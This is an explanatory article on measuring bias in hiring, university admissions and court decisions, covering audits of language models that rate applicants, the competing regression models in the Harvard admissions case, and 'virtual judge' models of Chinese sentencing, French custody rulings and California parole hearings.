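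The swap produced a clearer result, with higher ratings for women and generally for minority applicants. Gaebler and colleagues checked the swap by asking the models to identify the race and sex of the altered applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. The pattern in GPT-3.5 persisted when they reworded the instructions, left out the interview transcripts or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the research eventually covered 11 models, and the differences were often a few percentage points.

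Some earlier audits found the opposite. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied retrieval models, which convert each CV and job description into a list of numbers and rank the CVs by how closely the lists match. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) write in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that these models reproduced many of the racial and gender disparities found in older hiring software. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since Gao and colleagues found no significant preference for White names in any of the 13 models they tested from 2024 or later. It is also somewhat uncertain how much of a retrieval model's reaction concerns race or sex, because Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that such models can react about as strongly to edits unrelated to either.

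### Why does the answer depend on the task?

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models saw each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, and chose the woman more often. When they rated the CVs one at a time, they gave men and women nearly equal ratings.

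Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, cites that result and reports a broader test of 20 models. Some of the choices were for something desirable, such as a promotion or a university place, and others for something undesirable, such as a layoff or an eviction. The results of the main audits differ by task as well as by model:

| Model audit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate one application from 1 to 5 | Moderately higher ratings for women |
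| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to one applicant | From 1.9 points in favour of men to 5.8 in favour of women |
| Rozado | Pick one of two people for something desirable | The woman, 56.4% of the time |
| Rozado | Pick one of two people for something undesirable | The man, 51.3% of the time |

Part of the difference in size is arithmetic, because the same preference can look large or small depending on how selective the task is. Suppose a model gives every candidate a score, the scores follow a bell curve, and being a woman adds 0.23 of a standard deviation. If the model compares a random man with a random woman, it will pick the woman 56.4% of the time, as in Rozado's test. If it instead screens people one by one and passes half of them, the gap between women's and men's pass rates will be nine percentage points. If it passes only 10%, the gap will be four points, and if it passes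 98%, about one.

This doesn't explain why the preference almost vanished when Rozado's models rated CVs singly, because a bonus of that size should also have raised women's average rating. I suspect that comparing a man and a woman side by side makes sex more relevant to the answer than rating a single CV does. Most of the CVs may also have been good enough to get the same rating, which would leave little room for a small preference to have any effect.

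The models picked the woman 6.4 percentage points more than half the time for desirable outcomes, such as promotions, and 1.3 points less than half the time for undesirable ones, such as layoffs. If they had only favoured women's interests, the two gaps would have been about the same size, and if they had only tended to name the woman, they would have picked her more than half the time for layoffs too. A tendency to benefit women of (6.4 + 1.3)/2 = 3.85 points combined with a tendency to name the woman of (6.4 − 1.3)/2 = 2.55 points would produce both results. This split is rough because the two sets of choices involved different stories, but it suggests that an audit of promotions alone would misjudge how such a model handles layoffs.

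The order of the candidates can affect a model's choice more than their sex does. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always listed the man in the same position would mostly measure the effect of that position. The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which concerns hiring in Japan, discusses an earlier study in which ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates followed the gendered language of job advertisements.

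An emulator audit should give the model the same task the recruiters had. If they judged each application as it arrived, the emulator should too. But if they chose five people from a pile of sixty, a model that reads one application at a time can't compare the applicants, and that alone may make an applicant's sex affect its decisions differently from theirs.

### Are the newest models fair?

The latest results are more reassuring about average gaps than about individual decisions. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score 572 real CVs for 11 jobs. Two, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are general language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are decision models, which return a choice or probability without writing text. The researchers added a single line to each CV that either gave a name or stated the candidate's sex, ethnicity or origin.

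Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant gap in average scores. JEV did, but its largest gap was 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

It would be wrong to conclude that JEV is the more biased of the three. When the CV stated the candidate's sex, JEV scored women 0.12 points higher than men, and GPT-6 Luna scored them 0.33 points higher. Only JEV's gap was significant, because JEV gives almost the same score every time it reads the same CV. Luna's score for an unchanged CV has a standard deviation of 4.11 points from one run to the next. For a comparison of two runs over 572 CVs, that variation alone gives a margin of error of about

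1.96 × 4.11 × √2 / √572 ≈ 0.48 points

so the audit could easily have missed a gap four times as large as JEV's 0.12.

When Ul Haq and colleagues reran the models on unchanged CVs, about 30% of the candidates on Luna's five-person shortlists and 18% of those on Sol's lost their places in a typical run. When they added a line stating the candidate's sex, 37% of Luna's shortlisted candidates lost their places. The figure was the same for "male" and "female", so most of the change seems to be noise.

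The test used only two names for most groups, and all the CVs were in English, so it can't show that any of these models is fair in general. Another reason for caution comes from an audit by Yashwant and colleagues at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. They tested software that matches candidates to jobs, using 100 invented candidates and nine variations in details such as sex, age and disability. Scores and shortlists stayed within the audit's limits, but another of its measures gave a borderline warning for the neutral version, which contained no such details.

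### What would an audit of one employer need?

To test the recruiters at the logistics firm, an auditor would need the complete applications as the recruiters saw them. Many employers keep only a few fields, such as years of experience and highest qualification. If the recruiters also read a cover letter or a note from a current employee, the auditor would need that too, as far as data protection law allows.

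The auditor also needs to know when and why the firm rejected each person. Some people may be marked "not hired" because they withdrew or applied after the firm had filled the job, although no recruiter judged them unsuitable. Suppose 40% of applicants lacked a driving licence that the job required. The firm would have rejected them whatever their sex, so a two-point gap among all applicants would be a 3.3-point gap among the 60% for whom the recruiters had a real choice.

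An auditor should not give the emulator the recorded reasons for a decision. If a file contains "rejected, not enough leadership experience", the emulator can predict the decision from that, and changing the applicant's sex will have almost no effect. The auditor should use the reasons to sort the cases, then remove the reasons from the files. They aren't wholly reliable even for sorting, because a recruiter who dislikes hiring women may still write "not enough leadership experience".

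It also matters who made each decision. If one recruiter favours men by five points and another favours women by five, and they handle equal numbers of similar applications, an auditor using an emulator of the whole firm may find no bias. If the emulator is also given which recruiter handled each file, the auditor could find both biases, provided there are enough files. The auditor must also separate out any applications that screening software rejected before a person read them, since those rejections call for a model audit of the software.

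### How many decisions are enough?

Take the contact rates from the experiment on large employers, 25% for one group and 23% for the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this two-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.77] / 0.02² ≈ 7,150

or about 14,300 altogether. This is about 14 times as many applications as Kline and colleagues aimed to send to each company.

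The total depends on who applies and how predictable the decisions are:

| Situation | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women | 14,300 |
| Women make up 20% of applicants and have the lower rate | 22,000 |
| Equal numbers, and the files explain 30% of the variation in decisions | 10,000 |

The last row assumes that men and women have similar files. If they don't, the auditor needs more decisions, because the effect of sex is harder to separate from that of everything else.

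Few employers make this many comparable decisions before their staff and requirements change. If the logistics firm has 4,000 usable applications, half of them from women, the smallest gap it could reliably detect is about 3.8 percentage points. If ten recruiters shared 14,300 applications equally, the smallest detectable gap for each recruiter would be about 6.3 points. In either case, the auditor would detect a large bias but probably miss one of two points.

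An emulator audit may seem to need far fewer files, because it tests each person in both versions. For pairs, the number needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / skew²

Detecting a skew of two points takes about 1,650 pairs at the 8.4% flip rate that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found in Bordeaux, and about 5,500 pairs at the 28.2% flip rate in Boston.

These smaller numbers are misleading because they apply only to the emulator. Each real applicant received one decision, as a man or as a woman, and a second version of the file adds no information about the recruiters. Suppose the recruiters were fair and the auditor trains an emulator on 3,000 of their decisions, half of them about women. The standard error of the gap in those records is about 1.6 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of at least two points, in either direction, about one time in five. The emulator could reproduce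 that accidental gap, which would then be statistically significant in a test on a few thousand pairs.

To measure this risk, the auditor can draw a new set of 3,000 files at random from the original training files, allowing repeats, train another emulator on it and run the audit again. Repeating this perhaps fifty times shows how much the skew depends on which applicants happened to be in the records. The triage researchers redrew only the test pairs, which leaves that uncertainty out. The omission mattered less for the Bordeaux emulator, which learned from half of more than 140,000 files, than it would at a firm with 3,000.

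## What has been learned about university admissions?

Selective universities make many more decisions that can be compared with one another than most employers do. When Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian Americans, the university had to hand over complete records on more than 150,000 domestic applicants to the classes graduating between 2014 and 2019. Two economists, one for each side, modelled the same decisions and came to opposite conclusions.

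### Two models of Harvard's decisions

At the time, universities could lawfully give some weight to race in order to admit a diverse class, and Harvard openly did so. The economists disagreed about whether Harvard held Asian American applicants to a higher standard than White applicants. The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) describes the data, which included each applicant's test scores, grades and family background, the ratings from Harvard's admissions officers, and the final decision.

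Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiffs, and David Card, for Harvard, both used logistic regression. In simplified form, the equation is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *bX* + *gA*

where *p* is an applicant's chance of admission, *X* the recorded characteristics, and *A* is 1 for an Asian American applicant and 0 for a White one. To turn *g* into a difference in admissions, the economist calculates each Asian American applicant's chance twice, with *A* set to 1 and then to 0, and averages the differences. This is essentially an emulator audit with an equation in place of the language model.

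The two models differed in five main ways:

| Choice | Arcidiacono | Card | The court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' "personal rating" of each applicant | Left out | Included | Considered both versions |
| Athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on the dean's or director's list | Left out | Included | Preferred to include them |
| Six years of decisions | One model | One model per year | Preferred one per year |
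| Parents' jobs, intended career, interview with staff | Left out | Included | Preferred to include them |
| Effect of race can differ for disadvantaged applicants | Yes | No | Preferred yes |

Most of these choices could reasonably be argued either way. Harvard admitted 43.6% of the applicants in the second row and 5.5% of everyone else. Within that favoured group, Asian Americans did about as well as White applicants, and Arcidiacono accepted that Harvard had probably not discriminated against them. He left the whole group out because its advantages made it untypical. The court replied that the group made up about 30% of each admitted class, and that excluding the people least likely to have suffered discrimination would distort the result.

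Arcidiacono's model showed a statistically significant penalty for Asian Americans, and Card's showed a slight one that could easily have been chance. When the court combined the features it preferred, the penalty was significant only if the model left out the personal rating.

The court called the effect slight in both cases, at well under one percentage point. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) estimated that the admission rate of typical Asian American applicants would have been about one percentage point higher if Harvard had treated them as White, and described this as a 19% increase. The estimates come from different models, but part of the disagreement is about how to describe a small number. When a university admits 5% of applicants, a gap of half a percentage point equals a tenth of an applicant's chance of admission.

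### The personal rating

Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant a personal rating, which covered qualities such as character, leadership and grit. Arcidiacono estimated that an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong rating, and would have had a 21.6% chance if race had no effect. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating, and the court accepted that the gap existed.

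The rating may be a tainted control. Suppose a strong rating raises an otherwise similar applicant's chance of admission by 10 points. The 3.8-point shortfall in strong ratings would then lower Asian American applicants' admission rate by about 0.4 points, and none of that reduction would show up in a model that holds the rating fixed. Arcidiacono and his co-authors report roughly this pattern, since including the rating cut their estimated penalty by less than half.

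Card argued for including the rating because it contained information missing from the rest of the data. Officers based it partly on essays and recommendation letters, which the database reduced to a few scores or left out. If White applicants had stronger letters on average, a model without the rating would attribute the effect of those letters to race. There was some evidence that their letters were stronger. Among applicants with the second-highest academic rating, about 43% of White applicants and 37% of Asian Americans had very strong recommendations. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) defended Card's choice on appeal.

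Arcidiacono's own results also gave Card's argument some support. His models of the academic and extracurricular ratings showed an advantage for Asian Americans, which he attributed to strengths missing from the data. If missing information could explain that advantage, it could also explain a disadvantage in the personal rating.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts concluded that most of the gap in personal ratings probably came from what schools sent to Harvard or from real differences between applicants. It acknowledged that unconscious bias might have had a slight effect and that nobody had fully explained the gap. It also relied on testimony from admissions officers that they had not used race in the rating and had noticed no discrimination. That testimony is weak evidence against a small unconscious bias, because someone reading files one at a time would be unlikely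 to notice four fewer strong ratings in every hundred. The judge's remark that the plaintiffs had not produced a single file showing animus, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College admissions process upheld* (2019), is also weak evidence against such a bias.

An appeals court upheld the ruling, and the judges distinguished between a rating that is correlated with race and one that race influences (The College Fix, *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules*). In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and made it illegal for colleges to consider race in admissions (Gupta, *California’s long-standing affirmative action ban hints at what’s to come*). The Court based its decision on Harvard's open use of race, so it didn't settle which economist had the better model.

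### Would an emulator have settled the dispute?

An auditor using a language model would also have had to choose whether to include the personal rating. As with the manager's ratings in the promotion example, including it could hide a bias, and leaving it out could make a fair process look biased.

The officers' written comments are even riskier to include. Some officers used the phrase "standard strong" for a good applicant who didn't stand out. In a sample of one tenth of the applicants to one class, 255 had that label, and Harvard admitted none of them. An emulator could use the label to predict the decision regardless of the applicant's race, just as it could use a recruiter's recorded reason for a rejection. But officers had applied the label to about 15% of the Asian Americans in the sample and 12% of the White applicants, so the label itself could reflect bias.

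A language model would have had one advantage, the ability to read essays and letters. The court doubted Arcidiacono's model of the personal rating partly because the model included nothing from the essays. An auditor could train an emulator to predict that rating from the full application, then change the applicant's race and see whether the predicted rating changed. A teacher's lukewarm letter would be the same in both versions, so the audit would test for bias in Harvard's readers rather than in the teacher, as the court's question required.

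The evidence in the case would not have been enough to do this. The 150,000 records were database entries, and the plaintiffs analyzed only 480 complete applications, far too few to train an emulator that could detect a one-point gap.

### Models trained on real admissions decisions

In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) trained a model on a selective American university's admissions decisions to help officers decide which files to read first, rather than to test for bias. They used 13,248 applications from 2019–20 and a method that combines many small decision trees. The model predicted who would be admitted more accurately than a ranking based on SAT scores, and its top-ranked group had about the same demographic make-up as the admitted class. But the researchers had no recommendation letters, transcripts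 or college-specific essays, so the model lacked much of what the officers read.

A later paper, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when such a model no longer has information about race. The researchers trained a model on 44,293 applications from three years and used it to rank 15,540 from the fourth. They then measured the share of applicants in the top fifth who were Black, Hispanic, Native American or Pacific Islander.

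| | Share from these groups |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% |
| Applicants the university admitted | 51% |
| Top fifth, model with race | 53% |
| Top fifth, model without race | 20% |

Removing race hardly changed the academic strength of the top fifth. The average test score rose from the equivalent of about 1480 on the SAT to about 1490.

The fall from 53% to 20% shows that the model had relied heavily on race to predict the university's decisions. The university could lawfully consider race in those years, so this isn't evidence of a hidden bias. The researchers also simulated the order in which officers would read the files, and no officer read an application without the race information to see whether the decision changed. An emulator audit of the same records would presumably find a large effect of race too, but it would mostly measure a policy the university had never concealed.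 Training one emulator on decisions from before the 2023 ruling and another on decisions from after it would be more informative, because it would show whether the effect disappears.

Individual predictions from these models are unreliable. Lee and colleagues trained the model that included race 1,000 times on different random samples of the same data. Only 9% of applicants were almost always in the top fifth, while 31% moved in and out of it depending on the sample. An auditor who listed the applicants whose predictions changed with their race could get a rather different list after retraining the model.

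One experiment tested the human readers, though not for bias. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each shown with a score from 1 to 10. Each score came from one of two models, chosen at random. The models differed only in that one was trained on an extra year of data. They were about equally accurate, and about 87% of the time, each would rank an applicant the university had admitted above one it had not. Yet they gave different scores to 73% of the applicants.

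When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. But the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Since the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, the higher score could still have improved an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter.

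All these results come from highly selective institutions. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) modelled outcomes across the whole range of American colleges and found that policies on race and testing mattered less at the less selective ones.

### Do language models favour poorer applicants?

Real applications are hard to obtain, partly because of privacy, so people who audit models tend to invent them. For *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 applicant profiles, using published statistics to make grades, test scores and activities vary realistically with family income. They asked four small open models to act as admissions officers at 60 real colleges, and sent them about five million prompts in all. In most prompts they asked only for a decision, but in about 240,000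 they also asked for a short explanation.

The models favoured applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college and those who qualified for a fee waiver, a sign of low income. The table shows how much each characteristic multiplied the odds of admission, after adjusting for academic performance and the other characteristics. It omits Llama 3.1, which rejected nearly every applicant unless it was required to explain its decisions.

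| | First in family: decision only | First in family: with explanation | Fee waiver: decision only | Fee waiver: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1.89 | 1.38 | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 5.75 | 3.54 | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 2 | 10.30 | 7.22 | 1.86 | 2.10 |

These are large effects. With odds multiplied by 10.3, a 10% chance of admission becomes 53%.

Asking for an explanation weakened four of the six effects and strengthened two, although the paper's summary says that explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants. Hardship often appeared in the explanations as a reason to admit someone with weaker grades, but a reason can appear more often without having more influence on the decisions.

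These results don't show how admissions officers decide. The models had not learned from any college's decisions, the applicants were invented, and the profiles contained no essays or letters. Nghiem and colleagues contrast the models' preference with real admissions, which they say often put these applicants at a disadvantage. Mistral also didn't match real colleges' selectivity, admitting more than 40% of applicants even to colleges that accept fewer than 15%. The same limit applies to Rozado's study, which included a choice between two applicants to an elite university.

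### One place, two applicants

A university with a fixed number of places can admit one applicant only by turning away another, whereas an employer with one more good applicant than expected can sometimes hire both. This difference affects how an auditor should add up changed predictions.

Suppose a fifth of a university's applicants belong to one group, and an emulator predicts that each of them would have a chance of admission one percentage point higher if the university treated them as White. Among 1,000 applicants, that is two extra admissions. To keep the class the same size, the university would have to raise its standard enough to admit two fewer people. If the higher standard reduced everyone's chances equally, the group would gain 0.8 points rather than 1, and everyone else would lose 0.2. The prediction may therefore be right for any one applicant, but adding up the predictions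 would overstate the group's gain.

In *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) show that a model that judges each file separately against a fixed standard can't represent any process with limited places. Ranking the applicants and admitting the top ones solves the problem only if the school uses a single ranking. They tested this with the admission rules of 199 high school programmes in New York City. They trained models on outcomes for the 2021 applicants, then gradually replaced those applicants with 2022 applicants while keeping the rules the same. Accuracy barely fell for rules based on one ranking, but fell more for rules that filled places from several rankings, such as separate ones for pupils with low, medium and high grades.

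An auditor can avoid part of this problem by training and testing on applicants from the same year, who competed for the same places. Pooling several years, as Arcidiacono did, gives the model more data but mixes decisions about different sets of applicants.

A university that chooses its class as a group is harder to test for bias. Dong and his co-authors imagine a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists. When one more cellist applies, the department admits her and a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and turns away two bass players to make room, though nothing in their files has changed. If the bass players that year were mostly men and the violinists mostly women, an emulator could learn a preference for women that nobody in the department had.

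A university's preference may also depend on who else has been admitted. For example, it might favour women in engineering until they fill about half the places, and then stop. An emulator that processes one file at a time would estimate the average preference across both stages, which would be inaccurate for each.

### Essays and intended preferences

Under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision, colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, as long as they credit her for a quality such as courage or determination and not for her race.

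Linh Tran's essay about the boys who mocked her brother on the school bus shows how hard it is to test for that difference. Suppose the auditor changes her name and background to those of Emily Clark from Ohio and removes the story, and the predicted chance of admission falls. The readers may have favoured Asian applicants, which is unlawful, or admired Linh for getting a school board to rewrite its complaints procedure, which is lawful. A better comparison would keep the achievement and change the reason for it, so that the boys mock her brother's stammer and she still collects stories from eleven families. If the prediction then stays the same, the readers were probably rewarding what she did. If it falls, they may have been rewarding her race or may have thought that standing up to racism took more courage.

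Changing an applicant's name and stated race would leave other clues about the applicant in the essay. Alvero, Domingue and colleagues (2019), in *AI and Holistic Review*, studied 283,676 application essays and found that even simple models could distinguish essays by students of different incomes and genders.

If an auditor adds a fee waiver to a file and the predicted chance of admission rises, the emulator has probably learned the college's deliberate policy of helping poorer applicants. That policy can also distort an audit for racial bias. Lee and colleagues had no family incomes in their admissions data, so they used fee waivers as a rough substitute. If officers could tell from an essay that a family was poor but the emulator's data didn't show it, the auditor could mistake a preference for poorer applicants for a racial one.

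An audit that changes only an applicant's race would miss any disparate impact from preferences for the children of alumni. Harvard admitted 35.2% of these applicants whether they were Asian American or White, but Asian Americans were less likely to be in the favoured groups.

A university can pursue a racial goal without treating any two applicants differently because of race. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* examines the University of California, Los Angeles, which could not lawfully consider race but was under pressure to admit more minority students. In 2006 it adopted a new process that judged each applicant as a whole. The share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities rose by about three percentage points, but the new process mainly changed which applicants were admitted within each racial group. If the university's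 application readers applied the new criteria the same way to everyone, a perfect emulator audit would show no effect of race, even though race was the reason for the change.

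## What has been learned about courts and parole boards?

Courts often publish the facts and outcome of each case, and researchers have used these records to train models to predict judges' decisions. These are the models most similar to the triage emulator. Researchers have mostly used them to compare groups of judges, or one judge with the rest. None of the main projects changed a person's sex or race in a file to see whether the predicted decision changed.

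### Virtual judges in China

In *Equality before the Law*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) studied whether Chinese courts give similar sentences for similar crimes. They write that ideally, judges from different regions would decide the same cases. Since that was unrealistic, they trained a separate model, called a "virtual judge", on each region's past cases. Each virtual judge then predicted the prison term in every test case, and they measured how much the predictions differed.

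The cases came from a collection of 2.6 million criminal judgments. For each crime, the researchers took the same number of cases from every region, never more than 5,000, and kept a fifth for testing. Most of their virtual judges were small neural networks designed to predict prison terms from a description of the facts.

With *K* virtual judges, the disagreement on a case *c* is

*S*(*c*) = √[ (1/*K*) Σᵢ (*F*ᵢ(*c*) − *F̄*(*c*))² ]

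Here *F*ᵢ(*c*) is the sentence that virtual judge *i* predicts, rescaled by subtracting the average real sentence and dividing by the standard deviation of real sentences. *F̄*(*c*) is the average of the *K* predictions. The final score, the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient, is the average of *S* over all test cases. Suppose real sentences for theft have a standard deviation of ten months, and two virtual judges predict 14 and 10 months for the same case. Each prediction is two months, or 0.2 standard deviations, from their average, so the score for that case is 0.2.

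To compare how judges treat men and women, Wang and colleagues trained one virtual judge on men's cases and another on women's, then gave both every test file unaltered. This avoids the side effects of rewriting files. But a model trained only on men's cases may handle women's files badly for reasons unrelated to how judges treat women.

The researchers tested their score by adding a known amount of inconsistency to the sentences. They made a copy of the cases for each group and multiplied the sentences in each copy by a different factor. With two groups and an added inconsistency of 0.2, sentences fell by about 20% in one copy and rose by about 20% in the other, with some random variation. The correlation between the added inconsistency and the score was above 0.94 for every number of groups they tried.

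On the real sentences, comparing seven regions gave scores from 0.274 for intentional injury to 0.870 for providing venues for drug users. Comparing men with women gave scores from 0.163 to 0.353. Wang and colleagues concluded that sentencing is inconsistent both between regions and between the sexes, but much less so between the sexes.

### How much of the score is noise?

The score, like the flip rate, doesn't show the direction of a bias. A score of 0.220 could mean that women get longer sentences than men, that they get shorter ones, or that the two virtual judges disagree at random. Averaging the difference between the two predictions, with its plus or minus sign, would show which sex the courts treat more harshly, but Wang and colleagues don't report that average.

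A test with planted inconsistency suggests that random disagreement accounts for most of the scores for men and women. With no inconsistency planted, two virtual judges still scored 0.200 for theft and 0.153 for intentional injury. Comparing real men and women, with the same number of cases, gave 0.220 and 0.163. Scores in the planted test had a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs, so neither result is clearly above the baseline. That baseline is probably too low, because the two groups in the planted test had identical cases, while real men and women have different ones.

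The high correlation comes mainly from very large planted differences, including one that cut one group's sentences to almost nothing and doubled the other's. Planting a smaller inconsistency of 0.1, which makes one group's sentences about 22% longer than the other's, raised the theft score only from 0.200 to 0.214. The method could therefore have missed a substantial difference between men and women, so its results are poor evidence that sex discrimination in sentencing is rare.

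Wang and colleagues also split the cases from a single region into seven random groups, which removes any regional difference. These groups still disagreed, with scores of 0.371 for fraud and 0.262 for theft. Both are higher than the scores for men and women, but seven virtual judges usually produce a higher score than two. If the judges' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a two-group score should be about 0.64 times a seven-group one. Wang and colleagues do not make this rough adjustment, but their runs with nothing planted give similar ratios, 0.62 for theft and 0.67 for intentional injury.

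| Crime | Seven regions | Seven random groups | Random groups, rescaled to two (estimate) | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.24 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.19 | 0.182 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.17 | 0.220 |
| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.08 | 0.251 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.09 | 0.351 |

For fraud and drug trafficking, the virtual judges for men and women disagreed about as much as those for two random groups of cases would. For the last two crimes they disagreed more, but regional differences could also explain this if women's cases came from a different mix of regions than men's. Sentences for these two crimes vary a lot between regions, and the random groups came from one region, while the men's and women's cases apparently came from across the country. A random split of the national cases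 would be a fairer test.

The adjustment also weakens the claim that men and women differ much less than regions do. When rescaled to two groups, the regional score for theft is about 0.24, close to the score of 0.220 for men and women. The evidence of regional differences is strongest for traffic offences and picking quarrels, where the regional scores are more than four times those of the random groups.

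The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of groups. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in their virtual judges by training a shared encoder, the part of a model that converts text into numbers, on all seven regions. They then trained only the final step separately for each region. The score for theft fell from 0.376 to 0.056, though the courts and their sentences were the same. The average prediction error also fell, from 6.74 months to 5.18.

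Wang and colleagues interpret the lower score as a reduction in bias, but much of the original disagreement may have been noise, since each separate encoder was trained on only a few thousand cases. A shared encoder also limits how much the virtual judges can differ, so 0.056 may be too low. With BERT, a pre-trained language model, the same change lowered the score only from 0.305 to 0.194. Because these scores depend partly on the model, an auditor could not treat any one of them as a measure of the inconsistency of Chinese courts alone.

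A similar problem affects the finding that courts punish serious crimes more consistently than minor ones. The formula divides by the spread of real sentences, so if nearly everyone convicted of a minor crime gets a short sentence, a one-month disagreement counts for more than it would in a fraud case. The researchers also had only 500 cases per region for the two least serious crimes, compared with 5,000 for theft.

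### One model for each judge

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, applied the same idea to individual judges. The data covered 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider but does not tell them how to weigh these factors, so judges have plenty of room to differ. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and a general model on the rulings of everyone else. (The judges appear under invented names because French law restricts profiling them.)

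A language model reduced each ruling to categories, such as what each parent asked for, what the child wanted, any record of violence, and how close each parent lived to the school. Three standard algorithms then used the categories to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano measured performance with macro-F1, which averages separate scores for the three outcomes, so that the rare outcomes count as much as the common one. A perfect model would score 100.

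With one algorithm, all 13 judges' own models predicted their rulings better than the general model did, and with each of the other two algorithms, nine of the 13 did. The average advantage was roughly three to six points, depending on the algorithm. This gives some support to Zambrano's view that judges have stable habits of their own, as one would expect where the law leaves them so much discretion.

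The paper's most striking comparison is much weaker. The best judge-specific model scored 92.85 and the general model scored 82.63, but they were tested on different cases. The 92.85 comes from 63 rulings by a single judge. In a second run, the general model scored 88.59 on those 63 rulings and the judge's model scored 86.54, after making only three more mistakes than in the first run. With so few rulings, the margin of error on its accuracy is about seven percentage points either way. No judge's test set had more than 165 rulings.

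The judge-specific models may also have had an unfair advantage because some cases involved siblings. Zambrano counted a separate ruling for each child, so the 18,937 rulings came from only 10,306 cases, and appears to have divided them between training and testing without keeping families together. A judge's model could therefore have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a nearly identical ruling for a brother or sister. The general model didn't have this advantage because it was trained on other judges' cases. Keeping each family's rulings together in either the training set or the test set would remove the advantage.

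Some results also suggest that the judges ruled in similar ways. A model trained on about 500 rulings by one judge in Caen scored 82.22 on the general test set, while the general model, trained on about 9,600 rulings, scored 82.28. Most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, so their models may have learned the habits of the local court or the circumstances of local families.

Court rulings are a risky source for any emulator because judges write them after deciding. A judge who has decided in the mother's favor may write more about the father's failings, which become part of the file. Zambrano tried to limit this by using neutral categories instead of the judges' own words. In earlier research on France's highest civil and criminal court, models were at least 97% accurate. Zambrano thinks the models may have been picking up standard phrases the court uses when it is about to reject an appeal.

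Zambrano did not test for sex discrimination, but the data would allow an unusually simple test. Children went to live with their mothers in 67% of rulings and with their fathers in 22%. Nearly every category about the mother has a matching one about the father, so an auditor could swap them without rewriting any text. If the judges gave no weight to a parent's sex, the swap should change the emulator's prediction from the mother to the father in cases where it had predicted the mother would win. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the categories omit which parent the child had been living with.

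### 35,000 parole hearings

Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021) gave a fuller account of the plan in their Stanford HAI policy brief in *The Recon Approach*. They proposed two uses for machine learning in California's parole system. The first, reconnaissance, is analysing thousands of hearings to find out which factors influence decisions. The second, reconsideration, is finding individual decisions that seem out of line with the rest, so that someone can review them.

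Hong (2023), in *Project Recon*, analyzed 35,105 parole hearings held between 2007 and 2019 for people serving life sentences. The team had to sue for some of the records, and the candidates' race came from separate prison data because the transcripts did not state it. An average transcript had about 20,000 words, while most language models of the time could process only about 500 to 1,000. Legal experts therefore wrote rules to find the relevant passages, and a language model extracted facts from those passages, such as whether the candidate had a job offer. Hong then used regression to predict the parole decisions from these facts.

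With only the prison department's tabular data, the regression had a 73% chance of ranking a successful hearing above an unsuccessful one. Adding the facts extracted from the transcripts raised this to 82%.

Current models can process an entire transcript, so an auditor could train an emulator on the full text. The auditor would first have to cut the end of each transcript, where the commissioner announces and explains the decision. Even then, the commissioner's questions would remain, and they could carry bias just as a nurse's notes can.

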